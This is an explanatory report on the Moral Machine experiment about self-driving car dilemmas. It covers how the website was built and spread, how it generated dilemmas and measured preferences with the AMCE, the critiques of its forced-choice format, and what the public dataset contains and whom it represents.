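# Jean-François Bonnefon and the Moral Machine: the website, the dataset and "Crowdsourcing moral machines"

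## How the website was conceived, built and spread

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill and whom it should spare when its brakes have failed and someone is bound to die. Researchers at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put it online on 23 June 2016, and within 18 months it had gathered about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. The French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon conceived it with Azim Shariff, also a psychologist, and Iyad Rahwan, who led the Media Lab's Scalable Cooperation group. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, members of that group, built it. All five co-wrote the *Nature* paper that reported the results, *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), and they later defended their method in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020).

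A visitor judging a scenario saw two drawings of the same street side by side. In both, a self-driving car without working brakes was heading for a pedestrian crossing. One drawing showed what would happen if the car stayed on course, the other what would happen if it swerved, and a skull marked each character who would die. In an example that Awad and colleagues print, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings.

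Each session had thirteen such dilemmas. At the end, the site showed visitors which characters they had spared and sacrificed most often. It also showed how much nine features, such as age or the number of lives, had mattered in their choices compared with the average for everyone else. Visitors could share this summary, play again, or ask the researchers to leave their answers out of the study.

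### The trolley problem and the 2015 surveys

The dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment from a 1967 paper on abortion by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill several people, usually five, unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. In a well-known variant, a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a man into its path. Far fewer people accept this, although the number of deaths is the same, and philosophers have long looked for a principle to explain the difference.

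Someone has to decide how a self-driving car should act in an accident before the accident happens. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, argued that even very unlikely situations will occur once millions of autonomous vehicles are on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them regardless. The car might have to choose between harming several pedestrians and harming one passer-by, as in the original trolley problem, or between harming pedestrians and harming its own passenger, who may have bought the car.

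The three researchers put such cases to Americans in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it matched the level in the first survey.

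Respondents were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, they rated how likely they were to buy an AV on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more people. In the fourth, respondents divided 100 points among algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for the respondents' own cars.

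Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, since everyone gains if other people's cars minimise casualties but is tempted to ride in one that does not. Regulation is the usual remedy, but here it could deter buyers. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an AV without government rules on sacrifice and 21 for one with them. If AVs are safer than human drivers, the resulting delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the rules prevent in emergencies. The researchers added that they had measured public attitudes at the very start of a new issue, and that these might change.

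These surveys varied only a few things, chiefly the number of pedestrians, who else was in the car, and whether a human or an algorithm was driving. They did not test the effect of a pedestrian being a child or crossing on red. Every respondent lived in the United States. Adding more features multiplies the combinations into the millions, and comparing countries further multiplies the number of respondents needed. At 25 cents each, the 2.3 million people in the *Nature* dataset would have cost about $575,000. The team's need for very large numbers of unpaid participants shaped the website.

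### Who did what

The website began as an idea at Flour Bakery, near MIT, about six months before the launch, according to *Inside the Moral Machine*, a blog post by Awad and Dsouza that accompanied the *Nature* paper. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were there to discuss a follow-up to their surveys, and Rahwan sketched the concept in a notebook. He then took it to Awad and Dsouza, who spent a month trying out designs.

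According to the contribution statement in Awad and colleagues' manuscript, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research. They designed the experiment with Awad and Dsouza, who built the platform and collected the data. Bonnefon is not listed among the five people who analysed the data, but all the authors interpreted the results and wrote the paper. Pai-Ju Chang is not on the author list, but Awad's thesis acknowledges Chang's "significant contribution" to the site's development.

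The contribution statement supports calling Bonnefon one of the website's three originators, but it doesn't support two less precise accounts of who made the site. *Publishers Weekly*, in a review of Bonnefon's book, called the Moral Machine a site "that he built". In an interview in Politique Internationale's *The autonomous car*, Bonnefon credited "the team I lead at CNRS", the French national research centre.

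Bonnefon (2021) gives his own account in *The Car That Knew Too Much*, with four short chapters on the site's birth, the race to finish it, the launch and the traffic that followed. The French edition, *La voiture qui en savait trop*, came out in 2019. On the project page *Moral Machine*, Rahwan refers readers to the book for the full story.

### What the site had to do

Awad (2017) explained the reasoning behind the design in *Moral Machine*, a master's thesis that Rahwan supervised. According to the thesis, the site was meant to collect judgments on a scale that paid surveys could not reach and to get the public talking about the moral side of self-driving cars. To collect that many judgments, it had to go viral. Awad conceded that nobody knows in advance how to make a site do that, and followed common practice.

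The site had to be easy to enter and quick to finish so that as many people as possible would work through as many combinations as possible. The main page therefore led straight to the dilemmas, each of which took one click, or a tap and a confirmation on a phone. The site also had to be visually engaging, so it showed the characters as simple icons on a drawing of the road and hid the written account of who would die behind a button marked "see description".

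In an interview six years after the launch, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad said that the team would have liked to know as much as possible about the participants. The team limited the questions and text on the website to reach more people, and Awad called some of these decisions "not ideal for a scientific experiment".

The summary at the end of a session met another requirement, which Awad called a "personality mirror". For each of the nine features, it showed a horizontal scale with one marker for the visitor and one for the average user. Awad and Dsouza say they modelled the site on personality quizzes, which offer the same kind of comparison with other people. Visitors could also post the summary, which had its own permanent link and share buttons. The developers added the tags that social networks use to turn a link into a preview.

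To serve its second purpose, public discussion, the site had two modes besides Judge, the mode with the 13 dilemmas. In Design, visitors built their own dilemmas. They chose a road layout, added traffic lights if they wanted them, and placed characters on either side. They could also choose to have a character be injured or meet an unknown fate, whereas in Judge everyone on the losing side died. They then gave the dilemma a title and submitted it to a public gallery. In Browse, other visitors looked through the gallery, pressed a "Like" button and argued in a comment thread under each entry. They could not vote on the outcome, so the gallery produced no measurements.

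A fourth mode, Classic, was added later; in May 2017 Awad described it as not yet deployed. It presented three versions of the original trolley problem, without cars, so that the team could compare its AV data with older research. A separate paper in 2020 used the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries. The 40 million decisions in the *Nature* paper all come from Judge mode.

### Launch and spread

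Awad and Dsouza had meant the site as a "mere companion survey" to the *Science* paper. It crashed thirty minutes after it opened, as readers followed the link from press coverage of the paper. The two people who could repair the server were on a plane to a conference in Chicago. After landing, they worked in the taxi over a mobile hotspot, then in the hotel lobby, through the evening and for most of the next day. Awad and Dsouza describe the result as "a semblance of stability", but Awad later recalled that the site kept crashing for the first few weeks.

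The website launched on 23 June 2016, according to both Awad's thesis and the blog post, and the *Nature* manuscript also gives June 2016. Some outlets give 2014, which is impossible because Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan began their surveys on the subject only in June 2015. Others give January 2016, when Awad and Dsouza were probably still sketching the site. Awad and Dsouza remember the site and the *Science* paper appearing on the same day, although the journal dates the paper 24 June. The University of Oregon's *Prof Azim Shariff's work on driverless cars in Science and the NYT* (2016) reproduces a graphic from the press coverage dated 23 June, so the paper was evidently public a day before its official date.

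Traffic settled at a level sufficient for a decent study. Then, in early October 2016, Reddit users voted the Moral Machine onto the site's front page twice, causing its largest spike in traffic. More spikes followed as news outlets in various countries covered the site and popular YouTubers, including Jacksepticeye, filmed themselves playing it. Awad and Dsouza noticed that players in these videos tended to announce a rule, meet a dilemma that conflicted with it, change the rule, and grow more distressed with each round. The site was also popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian social network, and the developers made sharing buttons for particular languages.

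The team kept changing the site while large numbers of people were visiting it. In October 2016 they added an optional survey about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Between November 2016 and March 2017 they released versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each language, two bilingual native speakers translated the text and then translated it back as a check. In a blog post, Awad and Dsouza put the survey after the translations, but the methods section of the *Nature* manuscript has the reverse order, and Awad's thesis also places the survey four months after the launch. This report follows the manuscript and the thesis because both are more careful than the blog post and one of them was written much closer to the events.

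The order affected the data. People who visited only in the summer of 2016 could not provide information about themselves. When the largest single wave of visitors arrived from Reddit in early October, the site was available only in English.

### Why it went viral

"It's really hard to know what exactly made it so popular," Awad said of the website in *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, but guessed that the subject had a lot to do with it, because driverless cars fascinated people at the time and everyone had an opinion about machines that decide for themselves.

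Newspaper coverage of the *Science* paper triggered an early wave of visitors in June, and Reddit triggered another in October. The site was also designed to be easy to share, but the record doesn't show whether the design caused the spread. Testing that would have meant comparing the site with a version that lacked the summary or the share buttons, and none of the team's accounts mentions such a test. The site's success alone doesn't settle the question, because sites with the same features often fail and no papers are written about them.

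Awad and Dsouza list other developments from the period: the first major crash of an autonomous vehicle (AV), a US Department of Transportation policy statement on AVs, new companies and road tests, and a revival of online trolley-problem jokes after nearly two quiet years. They say they cannot tell how much the Moral Machine benefited from these developments and how much it contributed to them. Some of the attention the website received was hostile, and several prominent engineers thought the exercise pointless.

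### Counting decisions and visitors

Published totals for the site range from 30 million to 100 million decisions. Two talks also included figures. KSJ, MIT's fellowship programme for science journalists, reported on a seminar that Awad gave a month after the *Nature* paper. Bonnefon gave a later count in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, the abstract of a talk dated "Thursday June 3", which fits 2021.

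| Date of the count | Source | Decisions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Awad | 30 million | about 3 million |
| About December 2017 | Awad and colleagues | 39.61 million | 2.3 million |
| November 2018 | KSJ | 40 million | more than 4 million |
| Probably June 2021 | Bonnefon | nearly 100 million | "millions" |
| About 2022 | *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust* | 100 million | about 8 million |
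| About 2025 | Politique Internationale | no figure | almost 10 million |

The sources give different numbers of decisions because the site kept collecting them and each source gives a running total. The *Nature* figure is the total after 18 months, which KSJ repeated a year later. The totals imply about 2.8 million decisions a month up to May 2017 and roughly half that rate afterwards, a slow decline for something that went viral. The *Nature* paper uses about two fifths of the decisions the site had gathered by 2022.

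The head counts are harder to reconcile. The number of people falls from 3 million to 2.3 million while the number of decisions rises by almost 10 million, which a difference in dates cannot explain. Most likely, the larger figure includes everyone who visited and the smaller one only those whose decisions entered the analysis, though none of these sources states how people were counted. For the published results, 2.3 million is the appropriate figure. That gives an average of about 17 decisions per person, slightly more than one full session.

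## How the site generated dilemmas and measured preferences

The average visitor made about 17 decisions, far too few to show how one person weighs nine attributes. The Moral Machine therefore generated its dilemmas at random within fixed rules, and the researchers pooled millions of people's answers to estimate how much each attribute mattered. Awad and colleagues describe the rules and the statistics in a supplement to the *Nature* paper.

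### Building a dilemma

The site had 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and a female version of an athlete, an executive and a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session contained 13 dilemmas, in an order that varied between sessions. Twelve were divided equally among six attributes (species, social status, gender, age, fitness and number). In the other, any group of one to five characters could face any other group of one to five.

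For a gender dilemma, the generator chose a number from one to five and drew that many matched pairs, such as a female and a male doctor. The female characters went to one side and the male characters to the other. Age and fitness dilemmas worked the same way, except that both members of a pair had the same sex. An age pair could be a boy and a man, a boy and an elderly man, or a man and an elderly man, so "young" and "old" in the results mean younger and older.

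In species dilemmas, pets faced an equal number of humans. Status dilemmas paired characters from different ranks: the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom, the man and the woman in the middle, and the executives, doctors and pregnant woman at the top. Awad and colleagues say that these ranks reflect widespread perceptions, which they do not endorse. Their published result for status compares only homeless people with executives. For number dilemmas, the generator put identical groups on both sides, then added one to four characters, possibly pets, to one side.

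Gender is a convenient example for counting the different dilemmas the site can generate. It has seven matched pairs: adults, elderly people, children, large people, executives, athletes and doctors. A dilemma has room for five pairs, and each place can hold any of the seven or stay empty, which makes eight options. Pairs can repeat, and their order does not matter, so there are C(8 + 5 − 1, 5) = C(12, 5) = 792 ways to fill the five places. One of these leaves every place empty, so 791 dilemmas remain, of which 7 have one pair, 28 have two, 84 have three, 210 have four and 462 have five.

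| Attribute | What the two sides contain | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against humans | 193,038 |
| Social status | Lower rank against higher rank | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female against male | 791 |
| Age | Younger against older | 461 |
| Fitness | Less fit against fitter | 461 |
| Number | A group against the same group plus others | 1,168,629 |
| Total | | 1,421,927 |

The number dimension accounts for 82% of the combinations because its groups can include any character, but each session had no more dilemmas about number than about gender or age.

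The generator then varied three more attributes at random. The first was which of the two groups would die if the car stayed on course, with two possibilities. The second was whether one group, the other, or neither was inside the car, with three possibilities. Both groups could not be passengers, since that would have required a second car. The third was the crossing signal, also with three possibilities, since there could be no signal or one that meant a given group was crossing legally or illegally. Multiplying 1,421,927 by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 gives 25,594,686, the "approximately 26 million" dilemmas cited in the *Nature* paper.

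That total does not include the fully random dilemmas. Awad and colleagues count 14.1 billion of these, but their formula, with 20 characters and an empty slot, gives 53,129 squared, or about 2.8 billion. The error does not affect the results.

### Conjoint analysis and the AMCE

The researchers analysed the answers with conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features at once and estimates how each affects people's choices. Market researchers have used it since the 1970s to measure what consumers want. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out how political scientists could use it to identify causes. In one of their examples, Americans who respond differently to a Mexican and a Russian immigrant may be reacting to the country of origin, or to the education, language or religion they associate with it. Hainmueller and colleagues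 showed respondents pairs of fictional immigrants whose origin, education, profession and other attributes varied at random, and asked which they would admit. With enough answers, differences in education largely cancel out when one compares countries of origin.

In the Moral Machine, the younger group was as likely as the older one to be in the car's path, so a general reluctance to swerve could not be mistaken for a preference for the young.

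Hainmueller and colleagues also introduced the measure that the *Nature* paper reports, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). In the Moral Machine, it is the difference in a group's probability of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. For age:

AMCE = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older) = 0.49

In age dilemmas, a younger group always faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so their probabilities of being spared add up to 1. The AMCE of 0.49 is the difference between these probabilities, so participants spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these dilemmas and the older group in about 25.5%. For inaction over action, the AMCE was 0.06, which means that participants let the car stay on course about 53% of the time and made it swerve about 47% of the time.

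Two attributes, passenger status and legality, needed separate treatment. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have mixed the effect of sitting in the car with the effect of crossing on red. The researchers therefore estimated the passenger effect only from dilemmas without signals. For legality, they used only dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and another illegally. Since the site showed crossings without signals more often than the alternatives, they also weighted the data to correct for this when estimating the other effects.

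### What the *Nature* paper found

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The remaining preferences, from strongest to weakest, were for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues also used the fully random dilemmas to compare each character, standing alone, with a lone adult man or woman. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman had the highest chances of being spared, and the criminal had a lower chance than the dog.

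Participants' backgrounds made little difference to their preferences. The team analysed survey answers from 492,921 people and found that no preference reversed when they split the sample by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. For example, both men and women favoured sparing female characters, though men did so less strongly.

Preferences differed more between countries. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by their nine AMCEs. This produced a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The Eastern cluster had much weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for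 women and for the fit.

The clusters are based on standardised scores, which compare countries with each other, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a country's participants had the opposite preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses the country data to test language models, gives Japan as an example. Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more lives of the 130 countries, but its AMCE was still 0.374. By the same calculation as for age, Japanese participants spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

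Participants from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues did not try to establish what caused these differences.

The preference for sparing the young is the most awkward of the three strongest preferences for policymakers. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments should give in to the public, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time an AV sacrifices children.

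### How the choice of dilemmas affects the numbers

The main estimates use 35.2 million decisions, so random error is tiny, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. But the size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas people see, and collecting more data does not remove that dependence.

For most of the data collection period, the generator always set women against men, younger people against older people, and pets against humans. Late in the period, the team added a small share of dilemmas between similar groups, such as women against women, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimated that including these dilemmas with equal weight would halve five of the nine effects: species, status, gender, age and fitness.

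When two young groups face each other, one survives and one dies, so the young have a survival rate of 50% whatever participants think about age. The same holds for two old groups. If such dilemmas made up half the total, the young would survive in 62.25% of cases and the old in 37.75%, and the AMCE for age would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 without anyone changing their mind. The effects of legality, of being a passenger and of staying on course would grow, because participants would have fewer other differences to base their choices on. The effect of number would stay the same.

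All nine preferences would keep their direction under this change, but their ranking might not hold. Legality, now fourth, would rise while age fell by half, so it could well overtake age, one of the three "building blocks" that the *Nature* paper proposes for machine ethics.

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects more broadly to this use of the AMCE. Ganter argues that the AMCE measures how an attribute affects the chance of selection in a particular set of choices, and that it mixes people's preferences with the effects of how the choices are composed. The Moral Machine's like-against-like dilemmas are a clear example of this mixing. The figure of 0.49 accurately describes how people responded to the dilemmas they were given, but it does not measure a fixed level of concern for the young that would carry over to any other set.

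### Checks on the results

Conjoint analysis assumes that people's answers to a dilemma do not depend on when it appears in the session or on which side of the screen each outcome is shown. Awad and colleagues tested the first assumption by estimating the nine effects separately for dilemmas in each position from first to thirteenth. They tested the second by comparing outcomes on the left with outcomes on the right. The estimates changed little in either test. The mix of dilemmas that participants saw also closely matched the mix that the generator was supposed to produce.

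Another possible problem was that phones showed smaller characters and only one outcome at a time. Effects differed somewhat between mobile and desktop users, but their direction and order stayed the same. The same was true when the researchers kept only each person's first completed session, because some visitors may have answered differently after seeing the summary of their choices.

The largest concern about the interface was whether people could tell what the icons represented. Icons of a doctor and an executive are easy to confuse when they are a few millimetres high. Effects were larger when visitors answered with the written description open, and Awad and colleagues conclude that the published figures may underestimate the effects. That is plausible, but visitors who opened the description may also have been more careful to begin with, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

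These checks are good reason to trust the estimates as a record of how visitors answered the site's question. But they all divide up answers to that one question, so they cannot show how people would have answered a different one.

### Forced choice and equal treatment

The Moral Machine used a forced-choice format, in which visitors had to pick one of two outcomes and could not abstain or ask the car to treat both groups alike. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender still had to let either the men or the women die. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made the public appear to want cars to discriminate.

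Their main study used samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched each country's population. They asked one plainly worded question about each of the nine attributes except species. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others had a third option, which was to treat the lives of both groups equally.

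When respondents could choose only between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Respondents were randomly assigned to see two or three options, so the difference must come from the third option itself. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match those of the Moral Machine, but on gender only the direction matches. Their respondents split 87.7% to 12.3%, a gap of 75 percentage points, whereas gender was among the weaker preferences on the website. One likely reason is that their respondents had only gender to go on, while visitors to the Moral Machine could at least base their choice on whether the car swerved.

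In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For lawfulness, however, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, with 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred allowing a car on the road that considers only the structure of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to allowing one that also considers age, gender and status.

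Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), which *Nature* printed alongside the critique. They accepted that their participants could not state a preference for equality, but pointed out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list. This is a fair answer for age, but it works less well for the weak preferences, because a person may use gender to break a tie without wanting a car to do so.

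The team's next objection concerned wording. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one. The team suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less attractive. They noted that under the more neutral wording of the second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. (The journal's version garbles this as a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%"; the accepted manuscript has the correct wording.)

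The reply also included unpublished data. After a session, visitors who agreed to answer more questions saw nine sliders, one for each attribute, and could set any slider to the midpoint to express indifference. The team analysed the settings of 585,531 people. Most showed a clear preference for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, the most common setting was the midpoint. The results of the two methods clearly differed only for status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose the midpoint on the slider.

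Each slider began at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices. The team partly addressed this by looking separately at people who had moved a given slider, and found the same pattern. The slider data still support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status, because people who were asked directly mostly did not want cars to take these into account. Bigman and Gray's second study found a preference on lawfulness in the same direction as the Moral Machine's, so the main disagreement is about age.

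Bigman later returned to the question with Paulo and Kirchmair in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They observed that "treat equally" does not tell a car what to do when someone must die, so they replaced it with three concrete rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the groups. Each of the 102 participants judged nine dilemmas, which offered one of these rules alongside the two usual options. They chose the impartial rule 68% of the time overall, and most often when it meant staying on course (76%).

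Participants chose the impartial option in 90% of answers on gender and 74% on status, where a doctor faced a homeless person, but only 41% on age. In the other 59%, they chose to save the child. Paulo and colleagues report that support for equal treatment on age was 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's first study and 61.1% in the second. Support for ignoring age fell as the impartial option became more explicit about what the car would do, while support for ignoring gender stayed at or above about 90%. The samples differ and the last one is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern suggests that forced choice alone does not explain the Moral Machine's preference for the young, but that its preferences by gender and status are weak evidence of how people want cars to behave.

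## What the public dataset contains and whom it represents

Anyone can recompute these preferences, because the team published its data and code with the *Nature* paper in October 2018. The files are on the Open Science Framework, a free repository for research materials, as project 3hvt2. They include individual answers, with anonymous identifiers, and estimates for each country, and are enough to reproduce the paper's main results figures and most of the supplementary ones. Awad and colleagues state that others may use the data "beyond replication" to answer new research questions.

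The team also built a companion site, *Welcome to the Moral Machine Results Visualizer*, for readers who don't want to run code. Clicking a country shows its nine preferences against the world average, and clicking a second country compares the two.

### One dilemma in the file

In the individual-level data, each dilemma has two rows, one for each outcome, that share a response identifier. Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology later used this format to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The notes to that study's files, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), explain all 41 columns. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, and the rest describe the visitor, the session and the situation on the road.

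The notes give an example in which an American at a desktop computer answers the seventh dilemma of a session. These are the most important columns:

| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| ResponseID | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB |
| Intervention | 0 (they die if the car stays on course) | 1 (they die if it swerves) |
| Barrier | 1 (passengers) | 0 (pedestrians) |
| CrossingSignal | 0 (no signal applies) | 1 (crossing on green) |
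| AttributeLevel | Less | More |
| NumberOfCharacters | 4 | 5 |
| Saved | 1 | 0 |

The car, carrying a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat, is heading for a barrier. The pedestrians are the same four characters plus a male athlete. The visitor made the car swerve, so the five pedestrians died and the four passengers survived.

Some columns are easy to misread. The "Intervention" column describes the outcome, regardless of what the visitor chose. "Saved" is the reverse of the visitor's click, because visitors clicked on the drawing of the people who would die. At first, the developers forgot to store which attribute each dilemma tested. They later inferred it from the characters, but a fully random dilemma can look like one about age by chance. A stricter column holds the true type but is blank for the early dilemmas. The team's own filters required the inferred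 and true types to match, so they appear to exclude the early dilemmas.

The user identifier comes from browser fingerprinting, which recognises returning visitors by the characteristics of their browser. Someone who played on a phone and later on a laptop would probably count as two users, so the figure of 2.3 million people is an estimate. Some users may also be bots. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screened out bots before reusing the individual answers.

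### Who answered

Visitors completed 2.86 million sessions and asked the team to leave out 43,979 of them, or 1.5%. The team also excluded 33,838 answers that took more than half an hour. These exclusions are too small to matter much, so whom the dataset represents depends mainly on who visited the site.

The demographics of most Moral Machine users are unknown. About 586,000 users, roughly a quarter, gave demographic information in the optional survey, and the analysis of personal backgrounds used 492,921 of them. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues found that people who took the survey had much the same preferences in the dilemmas as the full sample, but this doesn't show that the remaining users were also mostly young men.

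The site inferred each visitor's country from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The public file contains the country but not the address. A tourist would count towards the country they were visiting, and someone using a VPN could count towards a country they were not in.

The 130 countries in the cultural analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. The largest national sample was about a fifth of all users, and the worldwide averages lean towards the countries with the most visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Awad and colleagues considered two alternatives. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let China and India dominate. They kept each country's actual share of visitors and acknowledged that all three options are open to criticism.

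The smallest samples are also imprecise. If 101 people in a country each make the average 17 decisions, and two in thirteen dilemmas test age, the country has about 265 decisions about age. The margin of error for its AMCE is about 0.10 in either direction. Awad and colleagues plot the countries' age preferences on an axis marked from 0.4 to 0.6, so chance alone could move a small country by half that range. The broad clusters are more reliable than any one small country's position.

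### Reweighting the American sample

The team used post-stratification to check how much the surplus of young men mattered in the United States. This method reweights answers so that the sample's mix of people matches a census. They divided the American respondents into 300 cells, based on six age groups, two genders, five income levels and five levels of education. They did the same with 15 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012–2016.

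The team weighted each respondent by dividing their cell's share of the census records by its share of the Moral Machine sample. For example, if older women with low incomes and little education made up 2% of the census records but only 0.2% of the sample, each of their answers would count ten times. The website had respondents in 280 of the 300 cells. The team dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the census records.

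The reweighting barely changed most of the effects. It altered the direction or rank of only one, the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, which was the second weakest of the nine. In the American data, the surplus of young men therefore does not explain the strong preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young.

Post-stratification cannot show how people who never visited the site would have answered. It assumes that they would answer like the visitors in the same cell, which Awad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". A retired woman who plays a viral game about car crashes may be unusual among retired women, and giving her answers ten times the weight increases her influence on the result. The team could also match only on the four characteristics that both datasets recorded, so it could not adjust for politics, religion or interest in technology. A full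 check would require repeating the analysis for the other 129 countries.

### Do the visitors resemble early adopters?

For their main results, Awad and colleagues instead reasoned that the sample was "arguably close" to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and more likely to adopt them early. They conceded that it would be hard to verify whether women make up only 28% of that population.

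The evidence for this is thin. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had asked respondents in their 2015 surveys how likely they were to buy an AV, but the website's survey, as the team describes it, had no such question. The closest questions were four about attitudes to machine intelligence, which the *Nature* paper did not use. Much of the traffic came from Reddit and from fans of popular YouTubers, and watching someone play the Moral Machine does not show that a person wants to own a driverless car. Early adopters are also only some of the people at risk, since driverless cars can hit pedestrians who have no interest in owning one. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that it was an interesting question who should make such decisions.

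Bigman and Gray's samples, which were more representative of Americans and Britons, provide better support. Their two-option results pointed in the same direction as the website's, so self-selection is unlikely to have created the main preferences in those two countries.

Awad and colleagues also point out that the country results follow known cultural differences. Across 72 countries, the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Random clicking would not produce that pattern. But if the site attracted similar young men everywhere, all the national figures could be biased in the same direction and the correlation would still appear.

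### The Classic mode data

The team released a second dataset from Classic mode, which presented the original trolley problem without cars. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who visited between June 2017 and March 2019. They included only people who had answered all three dilemmas, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

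In Switch, the original dilemma, the choice is whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to one, whose death would be a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, saving the five requires pushing someone into the boxcar's path, so the death is the means of saving them and involves physical force. Loop lies between the two because the death is again the means but no physical force is needed. Its side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the boxcar hits the one person and stops.

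On average across countries, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Acceptance followed this order in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern comes from basic features of human thinking, because cultural norms would be unlikely to produce it everywhere.

People were more willing overall to sacrifice someone in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Earlier research had found that people place less trust in those who endorse such sacrifices, and the researchers suggest that this loss of trust matters more where friends are hard to replace. The explanation remains tentative because Asian countries account for most of the association and relational mobility had been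 measured in only some of the countries in the sample.

This sample was also heavily skewed. Of the roughly 20,000 people who took the survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% were college-educated. That may have raised the figure for Footbridge, which is higher than in older research. Awad and colleagues mention another possibility, that younger generations have become more accepting of this sacrifice. The skew matters less for the ranking of the three dilemmas, because the same people answered all of them.

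### Reuse by other researchers

Some early studies used Moral Machine data before the public files were released, including those by Noothigattu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. Both groups included collaborators of the Moral Machine team, and Richard Kim was also one of the five people who analysed the data for the *Nature* paper. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* cites both groups' work as research that the dataset inspired.

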